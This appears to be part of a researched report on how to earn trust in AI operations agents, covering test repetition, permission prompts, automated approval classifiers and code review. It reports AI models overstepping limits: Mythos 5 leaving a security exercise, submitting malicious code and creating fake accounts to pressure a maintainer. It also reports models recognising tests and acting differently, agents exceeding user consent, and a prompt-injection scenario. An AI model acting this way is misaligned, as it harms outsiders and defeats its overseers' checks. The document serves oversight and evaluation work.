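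A steady average can hide this variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times through 32 scenarios. The standard deviation of its overall score was less than one point out of 100, but the model passed only 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and got mixed results on the other 16. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study of 60,000 runs in which a single run's score on a programming benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers used.

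In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and scored consistency on that task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all the runs agree and would be 0 if they split evenly. Four successes out of five score only 0.36. An agent that fails every time scores 1, because the score measures how predictable the result is, not how often the agent succeeds.

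Consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a model with more ways to solve a problem also varies more in which one it uses. They tested the models on web research and customer service, not server maintenance, and newer models have appeared since. The *ExpertCrowd-SWE* results from October suggest that the problem persists.

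#### A new version starts a new record

A company can replace an agent's model overnight, and the new one may behave very differently. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

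*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated exercises built to measure how often models would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The exercises were security contests, and AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so these figures are not accident rates for ordinary operations work. They do show that one version's good record is a poor guide to how the next version will behave.

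A new prompt can matter too. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing the meaning, some models did noticeably worse. Tool errors and changes to the format of data had little effect on most models, so a renamed field may need less retesting than a rewritten instruction. But if a new tool lets the agent do something it couldn't do before, such as delete a server, the old record contains no attempts at it.

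People's records also go out of date. Google warns that parts of a system may be rebuilt while an engineer's attention is elsewhere, which leaves their knowledge "historic at best". But the engineer keeps their general habits, and colleagues usually know what has changed.

#### Routine work says little about rare events

Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. But four in 481 million means very little as a failure rate. All four incidents came from exercises built by the same partner, in which the models were told they had no internet access but had it because of a configuration mistake. Only about 2% of the transcripts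 showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, so most of them could not have contained an incident of this kind.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of the AISI exercise, where the access was deliberate. In production, ten thousand successful server restarts are almost no evidence that an agent can restore a database after its backups fail. A team should count problem-free attempts separately for each kind of job, and it will usually have very few for the dangerous kinds.

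### Thousands of tests before the first day

A team can make up for the shortage of rare events in an agent's record more easily than in a person's, because it can stage the same outage a thousand times and wipe the agent's memory between attempts so that it starts afresh. A recruit couldn't sit through that many repetitions and would remember the answer by the second attempt.

Vrdoljak and colleagues collected 3,495 scored runs in ten days, about 500 for each model. An engineer making five changes a week would need nearly two years to make 500 changes. The cost of agent runs varies widely but needn't be prohibitive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that one job cost $0.08 a run with one coding agent and $1.86 with another, though both used the same model. At those prices, 3,000 runs would cost $240 with the first agent and $5,580 with the second.

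If an agent handled 3,000 varied rehearsals of a database failure without a mistake, the rule of three would put its failure rate on them at no more than 0.1%. Rehearsals also avoid the 60-week probation, because a failed rehearsal harms nobody and the team can run as many as it likes in parallel. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, injected faults into their agents' tools with a probability of 20%, far more often than a healthy system would produce them. But the result applies to production only if the rehearsals resemble real failures, and 3,000 copies of one scenario would bring back the problem of shared faults.

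Watching an agent act is much more informative than asking it what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues showed this by returning Mythos 5 to the point in the July incident just before it submitted the malicious code. They summarized the model's work up to that point, edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue from it with simulated tool results. In separate runs, they asked the model about the situation. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

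Most of the other models the researchers tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although its size depended on how the question was worded. For a trainee at Google, a good answer to a comprehension question is a sign that they can move on. An agent's good answer is not a reliable sign of readiness, so a team should test the agent with the rehearsal and the deliberately broken system instead.

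The team also has to decide what counts as a pass. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a test environment to production, with stricter levels for agents that act without human approval. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum results before the runs begin. That seems wise, because a team that has spent weeks on an agent will be tempted to lower the minimum if the agent misses it. The paper also keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, so an agent can't make up for breaking rules by being fast and consistent.

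Exams for agents need checking as well. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Vrdoljak and colleagues tested their graders by confirming that a correct solution got full marks and an untouched codebase got none. For 30 tasks, they also wrote cheating solutions, such as ones that edited the tests, and confirmed that these failed.

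### When the agent suspects a test

Newer models more often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, one that checks whether a model behaves as intended, only 2% of the time. The later Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less, so AISI can't say how much of the fall from 60% to 0.3% came from better behavior and how much came from recognizing the test. In separate evaluations, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when asked to.

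Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats its surroundings as fake might attack more readily than it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence, even when the model wrote that nothing was real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

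New hires know when they are being tested, but this does little harm because the tests mostly measure ability. An engineer can't find a memory leak just by realizing that a colleague planted it. The same should be broadly true of an agent's technical skill. But test awareness does undermine evidence of restraint, such as evidence that the agent would leave a database alone after being told not to touch it. A team can therefore trust thousands of clean rehearsals as evidence that an agent can do a job, but should give them much less weight as evidence that it will stay within its limits.

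### Taking access away after a failure

Google's training guide explains how trainees earn access but gives no procedure for taking it back. The closest equivalent Petoff and colleagues describe is the error budget, which applies to a service, not a person. If a service's target is to answer 99.9% of requests correctly, its budget is the remaining 0.1%. The team can release changes as fast as it likes while budget remains. If the service falls short of its target, the team takes steps agreed in advance to make it more reliable.

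Error budgets are a poor fit for individual engineers, because people who expect to lose access after a mistake have a motive to hide it. Google warns against burying outages to avoid blame. This objection mostly doesn't apply to an agent, which has no career to protect, although the people who run it may still keep quiet about its mistakes if they are afraid of losing a useful tool. An error budget for each agent therefore looks reasonable. A team could allow a certain number of minor failures a month and go back to approving every change once the agent reaches that number.

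Serious failures need a stricter rule because a simple count gives them no more weight than minor ones. The calculation that gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate after no failures gives about 4.7/*n* after one. A single failure in 300 changes therefore raises the bound only from 1% to about 1.6%, even if it deleted the customer database. A team would do better to decide in advance which failures end a permission immediately.

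The organization also has to withdraw the permission from every copy that uses the same model and instructions, since the others are likely to share the fault. AISI went further after the July incident and, according to Anthropic, no longer provides internet access as standard in its security tests.

An engineer who has deleted the wrong directory is probably less likely than anyone else in the company to do it again, but an agent may repeat the mistake the next morning unless somebody changes its instructions, tools or model. After any of those changes, the agent has to build a new track record. Before restoring its permission to delete files, a team can use AISI's method of replaying the situation from just before the mistake. Three hundred replays without a failure would be good evidence that the failure rate in that situation is below about 1%, as long as the team varies the details and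 checks whether the agent has recognized the test.

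## Pairing, shadowing and step-by-step approval

A trainee who has passed every rehearsal still hasn't dealt with a real outage, and shouldn't face the first one alone. Teams therefore pair the newcomer with an experienced engineer for a while. The closest equivalent for AI agents is the permission prompt, where the agent proposes an action and a person approves or rejects it before it runs.

### Shadowing on call

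At Google, trainees start shadowing after working through the on-call learning checklist. They receive a copy of each alarm, at first only during business hours. The on-call engineer remains responsible for the outage, so the trainee can think about it without time pressure. The two may share a terminal session, which lets the trainee see each command as the engineer types it, or sit close enough to compare notes. Afterward, the engineer explains what they did and why. If the outage deserves a written report, the trainee becomes a co-author. Google warns against leaving the whole report to the trainee, who might conclude that such reports are a chore for junior staff.

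Some teams then swap the roles, which is called reverse shadowing. The trainee becomes the on-call engineer and handles every alarm. The experienced engineer offers hints or help when the trainee needs them, but diagnoses the problem separately, because someone who only watched the trainee's screen could easily adopt the trainee's theory. Only the trainee changes the system, so everyone can tell afterwards which repair worked.

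Pairing a trainee with an experienced engineer serves three purposes. The trainee learns how to handle outages, the engineer learns how far to trust the trainee, and someone is present who can stop a mistake before it does much damage. Google suggests that trainees shadow several members of the team so that all of them become comfortable with the newcomer going on call. Pairing can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. An engineer who quietly corrects every slip protects the service but teaches the trainee nothing, and in a week with few incidents the engineer learns little about the trainee.

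Google gives no figures for shadowing, but researchers have measured a similar practice, pair programming, in which two people write the same code together. Hannay, Dyba and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of pair programming*, combined the published experiments that compared pairs with people working alone. Pairing had a small positive effect on quality, a medium positive effect on the time to finish, and a medium negative effect on effort, measured as total hours worked. By the usual convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a medium one about 0.5. At 0.5, the average pair finishes sooner than about 69% of people working alone. For example, if a job takes one person ten hours and a pair seven, the pair spends fourteen hours in total.

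The averages combine different results for simple and complex tasks. Pairs finished simple tasks faster but produced noticeably worse code, while on complex tasks they produced better code but spent considerably more effort. The results also varied a good deal between experiments, and Hannay and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which would make pairing look better than it is. The experiments didn't measure how newcomers perform in a live outage, but they suggest that a second person helps most on difficult work, and that having one watch everything takes a lot of effort for little benefit.

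### The permission prompt

Under step-by-step approval, a person reviews nearly every action before it happens. In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and waits for the user to allow or refuse them.

Approving an agent's actions one by one looks like reverse shadowing, with the agent as the trainee. But the experienced engineer at Google can compare the trainee's diagnosis with their own, while the person at a permission prompt often has just one line of text. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews how agents ask for approval and reports that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command. Previews of file changes and outlines of a plan give the person much more information, but products rarely attach them to single commands.

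*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

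Even someone who understands each command can miss a harm that builds up over several. Reading a list of customers may be fine, and so may emailing a report, but together they could leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval prompt that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined effect. An engineer who had followed an outage from the start would already know that history.

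Careful people don't necessarily look closely at approval prompts, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A colleague can check the code later, but a command can delete data and leave no trace in the code, so these developers were sometimes giving the least attention to actions that nobody could review afterward.

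### What 1,053 testers approved

The largest body of evidence on permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work.

Part of the gap probably exists because people want to keep some decisions and delegate others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. A plan therefore covers matters the user still cares about, while a permission prompt usually concerns a detail they have already handed over.

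Neither percentage measures how well people catch mistakes. Someone who rejects a plan in Claude Code can tell it what to change, so many of those rejections must be ordinary revisions. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

To find out whether people would approve a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

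Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. At this level of attention, a human check adds almost nothing to the automated one.

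Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

The main limit of the experiment is that the testers weren't working in their own codebases and had nothing they cared about at stake. An engineer would presumably pay more attention to a command aimed at their own customer database. But the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to spot. In 2017, a GitLab engineer ran an ordinary delete command that was wrong only because it ran on the wrong server. The refusal rate for experienced staff in production could be well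 above 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for the prompt to be a dependable safeguard.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and fewer interruptions mean more use. At Team and Enterprise customers that adopted the classifier, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests. However, evidence from elsewhere is consistent with the result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. It compared approving each action, automated review, and plain-language rules that people wrote in advance. According to the summary of results from 113 participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the rules blocked less of this overreach than either alternative,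 and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

### An automated approver

Anthropic calls the classifier arrangement auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on several of Claude Code's plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. With a few exceptions, each proposed action goes through these steps:

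1. If the action matches a rule that the user has set, Claude Code follows the rule, which may allow the action, refuse it, or require a prompt.
2. If the action only reads, or edits files in the project's own folder, it goes ahead.
3. Anything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. With the second stage, that fell to 0.4%.

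The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. If it received the explanations, an agent might get an action approved by claiming, for example, that it owned the server it wanted to delete. Leaving out tool results keeps instructions planted in a log or web page from reaching the classifier directly. This design deliberately gives the classifier less information than the agent has about why an action seemed sensible. In reverse shadowing, the experienced engineer stays independent of the trainee's reasoning for much the same reason.

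The design is weak at judging what the user agreed to. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go further than its user wanted, and an earlier version of the classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. The sample is small, but its cases are arguably more realistic than the clearly dangerous commands in the August experiment.

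When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with its other work. Other companies have adopted similar rules. *Auto Mode*, a feature guide for the coding agent Qwen Code, describes a classifier that also hands the next decision to a person after three consecutive blocks.

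By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks production deployments, changes to the structure of production databases, and merges of pull requests that no person has approved. A user can lift many of its blocks by naming the exact action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

That advice seems to conflict with an experiment in which people missed most of the danger, but it makes sense if the review is of a different kind. Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough, since even testers early in their sessions refused only 17%. A reviewer of a database migration would need to know what it will change, have time to think, and ideally have worked out their own answer first, as an engineer does in reverse shadowing. A team has time to do that for three migrations a week, but not for 300 commands a day.

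#### Willison's objections

The software developer Simon Willison agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, and that auto mode is better. But he points out that a classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through. Suppose a company's agents attempt one dangerous command a day. The classifier would let one through about every nine days, while reviewers who performed like the testers would let through about six a week. The classifier is a large improvement, but one dangerous command every nine days is still a lot for a production database.

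Willison worries more about prompt injection. The attack he has in mind uses a software package whose instructions include a command to fetch model files before running the tests. The command is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, because preparing files before a test is normal. Anthropic's classifier blocks some downloads of unfamiliar code, but this attack depends on looking like a download the project needs.

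He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Repeated runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike, so it is better to apply the rule of three to 72 tries than to 720, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 4%. The result is also weak evidence of how well the classifier itself works, because there were almost no successful attacks for it to stop. Even with all permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

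Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. This protection doesn't depend on the person or the classifier judging each command correctly. But an agent that repairs production has to reach something valuable, so some of its actions will still need judging.

### Earned trust or fatigue?

Engineers who shadow a trainee gradually watch less closely, which is the purpose of shadowing. People also watch agents less over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

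Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a steady growth of trust, in which people stop approving every step and instead watch for moments when they need to intervene. Data from its own staff offers some support for this. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If staff intervened less because the results were improving, they were supervising Claude as a sensible mentor would supervise a new colleague.

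In August, though, Anthropic suggested that many users were approving prompts by reflex, and its data on permission rules fits that view better. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance. About 5% of users had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had one that allowed nearly as much, such as any Python program. Someone who had come to trust the agent to run tests could have written a rule just for tests. Nearly all the users with rules had instead approved almost anything, which looks more like an attempt to get rid of the prompts.

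The decline in the 1,053-tester experiment also looks more like fatigue. Seeing fifty harmless commands is a fair reason to relax about another harmless one, but not to approve one that is plainly dangerous. Knowing the risks doesn't seem to help much either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. They may have used agents more, and so heard of more problems and clicked through more prompts.

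The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it first appears. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users started with a setting that required approval.

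An interruption also comes after the agent has begun to act. That is often soon enough when the agent is rewriting a file, because the user can restore the old version, but it is too late for a deletion like GitLab's.

Both explanations are probably true, for different people or for the same person on different days. A team can't tell from a log of approvals which one applies, which is a problem if it uses the log to decide when an agent is ready for more freedom. If staff approve nearly everything, following Microsoft's advice to stop asking about whatever they consistently approve will give Azure SRE Agent more freedom whether or not it is ready. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, similarly warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

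A team can get better evidence by borrowing from reverse shadowing. On a random sample of incidents, an engineer could write down a diagnosis and a repair before seeing what the agent proposes. The team could learn something about the agent from how often the two agree, which it can't learn from clicks on "approve". The team could also check its reviewers the way Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally replacing an approval prompt with one for a dangerous command that never runs. If the reviewers approve it, their approvals shouldn't count toward the agent's record.

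### What an agent keeps from a correction

Shadowing is also meant to teach the trainee. An engineer who hears once, during an outage, that the standby server must never take writes will probably remember it for years and apply it to standby servers elsewhere. Rejecting an agent's action doesn't normally change the model, so the agent can use the lesson later only if it is in the text the agent reads.

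Anthropic explains that if a user tells Claude during a session not to deploy until they have reviewed a change, the classifier enforces that instruction even if Claude thinks the condition has been met. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, and in a long session the program shortens older parts to save space. If the shortened version leaves out the instruction, the classifier no longer enforces it.

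An agent also learns little from a refusal that comes without a reason. The user may object to one command or to the agent's whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people say which. A trainee who doesn't understand a refusal can ask about it later. An agent that guesses wrong may try a slight variation on the same bad idea, which is one reason the automated approvers hand control back after several blocks.

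A lesson outlasts the session only if someone or something writes it down. Many teams keep a file of instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session, called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. Others keep playbooks, or save corrections automatically, as the Kiro team's incident agent does. Every copy of the agent can have a written lesson the next morning, whereas ten trainees would each have to learn about the standby server separately. Colleagues can also read, correct or delete a written lesson, which they can't do with a person's memory.

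But an agent may ignore a note, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in AISI's replays. A permission rule is firmer because the program enforces it whatever the model decides, but many lessons can't be written as one. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that people write in CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. An automated count found that those controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, but human checks suggested the true share was much lower. "Never commit secrets" is a typical gap, since a permission rule can block a command but can't check a file for passwords.

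Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that derives guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback and uses them to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. This is closer to how a trainee picks up a team's habits. But if the developers have been clicking "approve" without reading, the system could learn that they don't mind what the agent does.

A team that corrects an agent therefore has to decide where to put the correction. A permission rule is the safest place if it can express the correction, such as a ban on deleting anything on the standby server. If the correction calls for judgment, a note in the playbook may be the only choice, and the team can test the note by replaying the mistake. A mentor gets some reassurance that a correction worked by watching the trainee's next few shifts.

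## Review of changes before they reach production

A colleague reviewing a pull request sees the whole change with a written explanation and, in principle, has enough time to read both, while a person answering a permission prompt sees one line of text and has a few seconds to decide. An organization that already reviews its engineers' pull requests can put agents' changes through the same process without building anything new, but reviewing those changes can take a lot of people's time.

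### From submission to merge

Suppose a new engineer at an online shop wants to change how the site estimates delivery dates. The engineer opens a pull request with a short description of what the change does and why. The request then goes through these steps:

1. An automated system builds the program and runs its tests, a practice called continuous integration, or CI. If a test fails, the engineer corrects the code and the system runs the tests again.
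2. The engineer chooses a reviewer, or the system assigns one from a list of who looks after each part of the code.
3. The reviewer reads the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes, and comments on anything unclear or wrong. The engineer replies or revises the code.
4. The reviewer approves the request. Many teams set up the system to refuse any merge without this approval.
5. The engineer merges the change, and the pipeline deploys it.

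Tests and reviewers catch different problems. A test can confirm that an order placed late on Friday doesn't get a Saturday delivery date, and can repeat that check on every later change. But it covers only the cases somebody thought of. A reviewer might remember that the refunds team also uses the delivery-date calculation to decide when a parcel counts as lost, which neither the diff nor the tests would show.

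Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers name existing code outside the change. They did so in 6.5% of the 92,042 comments that people left on agents' pull requests. In one case, an agent had written documentation about evaluating data, and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because the automated method missed many references. Such comments were more common in larger codebases, whether an agent or a person had written the pull request.

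### What review achieves among people

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, studied review at Google through 12 interviews, a survey of 44 people and the records of 9 million reviewed changes. The median change was 24 lines, and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. The median review took less than four hours from start to finish, and developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

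Engineers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as their colleagues. Review therefore teaches new engineers some of what they would learn from shadowing. They make a real change, and an experienced colleague explains what is wrong with it before it can do any harm.

Review finds fewer faults than many people assume. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, who gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. But of 570 review comments in the study, only about 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while about 29% suggested improvements such as clearer or simpler code. Reviews also spread knowledge of the system and kept colleagues aware of each other's work.

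A count of comments probably understates the value of review, because one comment that prevents the loss of a customer database matters more than fifty about variable names. The count also leaves out mistakes that authors fix because they know a colleague will look. Still, reviewers are unlikely to catch most faults.

In earlier studies that Farrag summarizes, software with low review coverage had more defects after release, and so did modules whose reviewers lacked expertise in them. The share of useful comments rose over a reviewer's first year and was lower for changes that touched more files. Like the research on newcomers' faults, these are correlations from ordinary projects, so they can't show how many defects the reviews prevented. They do suggest keeping changes small and assigning reviewers who know the code.

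### Why approval boards did worse

Some organizations also require approval from outside the team, such as from a change advisory board, a committee that meets to approve planned changes to live systems. DORA, a research program now at Google, surveys technology workers about how they deliver software. In its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, respondents who needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

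Organizations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up review boards, which could explain part of the result. Still, peer review should do better because a colleague on the same team can read the code itself, while a committee with forty changes on its agenda has to rely on summaries. The colleague can also respond the same day, when the author still remembers the details.

A review board that meets once a week delays the average change by three and a half days. Teams often respond by saving up changes and releasing them together. If ten go out at once and the site breaks, engineers have to investigate ten possible causes instead of one.

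DORA recommends peer review during development, supported by automated tests. That advice assumes that a peer has time to read the change.

### When submissions triple

Suppose a team has eight reviewers who each spend two hours a day on review, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. The number of changes they can handle in a day is

(8 reviewers × 120 minutes) ÷ 30 minutes = 32

These assumptions are fairly generous. Two hours of review a day is about three times the average that Sadowski and colleagues found at Google. Developers there reviewed a median of four changes a week and spent a median of 2.6 hours on them, which suggests that half an hour per change is roughly right.

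If the team's engineers submit 25 changes a day, the reviewers have time to spare. If the engineers start using agents and submissions rise to 75 a day, but each review still takes 30 minutes, the backlog grows by 43 changes a day. After 20 working days, 860 changes are waiting, nearly 27 days' work even if no more arrive. To avoid a backlog without hiring anyone, the reviewers have to cut each review to 12.8 minutes.

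Keeping the reviews at 30 minutes would take 37.5 hours a day, or about 4.7 hours from each reviewer, which is more than half of a normal working day.

A reviewer with nine requests waiting before lunch will read each one faster, even if nobody has decided to shorten reviews. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory of how agents affect review. In these accounts, the most common response to a heavier load is to read less closely. Some writers also describe fatigue, or worry that engineers who only review will lose the programming skill that makes them good reviewers. These are opinions, some from companies selling review tools, and the theory doesn't estimate the size of any effect.

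Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and 77.8% of the respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. For 57.7%, the increase was moderate or significant.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular GitHub projects in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI.

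These figures don't show that people treat agents' work more carelessly than their colleagues' work, because some projects review very little of anything. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects:

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Of those reviewed: AI reviewers only | 58% | 53% |
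| Of those reviewed: people only | 8% | 25% |
| Of those reviewed: both | 34% | 22% |
| Share of all requests with a human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviewing agents' requests about as often as other people's, but they were much less likely to review an agent's request without an AI reviewer involved. About 26% of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a command to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's requests. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the code carefully or may just be passing on an error message.

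A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count that as no review, because the project's history looks the same as if nobody had read it. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so the comparison can't show whether the agents' work got less scrutiny than it needed.

Human review of agents' changes may also have improved since the early days of coding agents. In a separate sample of merged requests, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the level for people's requests, about 14%, by early 2026. But they also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if projects now require a review but each reviewer puts less effort into it.

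Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's work does if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if that developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person who examined the code for 40.1% of agents' requests. The comparable figure for people's requests was 21.5%.

### Who pays for the review

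An agent can write a change in a few minutes and leave someone else to work out whether it is correct. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents called this unfair and unsustainable "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

Most respondents were open to AI-written code but wanted the person submitting it to do some of the work first. About two-thirds required the tests to pass before they would start reviewing, and 41.8% required evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 64.9% selected.

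If a change is described as reorganizing code without altering its behavior, and its tests pass, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept it from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept it from an AI. For changes to logins and other security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%. These gaps may be overstated because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

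More than a quarter of respondents who explained how their communication had changed said they did less teaching and more checking when they reviewed AI-written code. One respondent no longer writes long educational comments on what looks like unedited AI output. That could be a loss for new engineers, who at Google received more than twice as many comments as everyone else. A newcomer who submits an agent's code may get a list of demands without the explanation that earlier newcomers would have received.

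A newcomer can still earn reviewers' attention. In judging the credibility of a newcomer's AI-written pull request, 82.4% of respondents gave high importance to a professional response to initial feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. Reviewers were judging the newcomer by the change under review, much as a mentor does on a shared shift.

### Code that looks right

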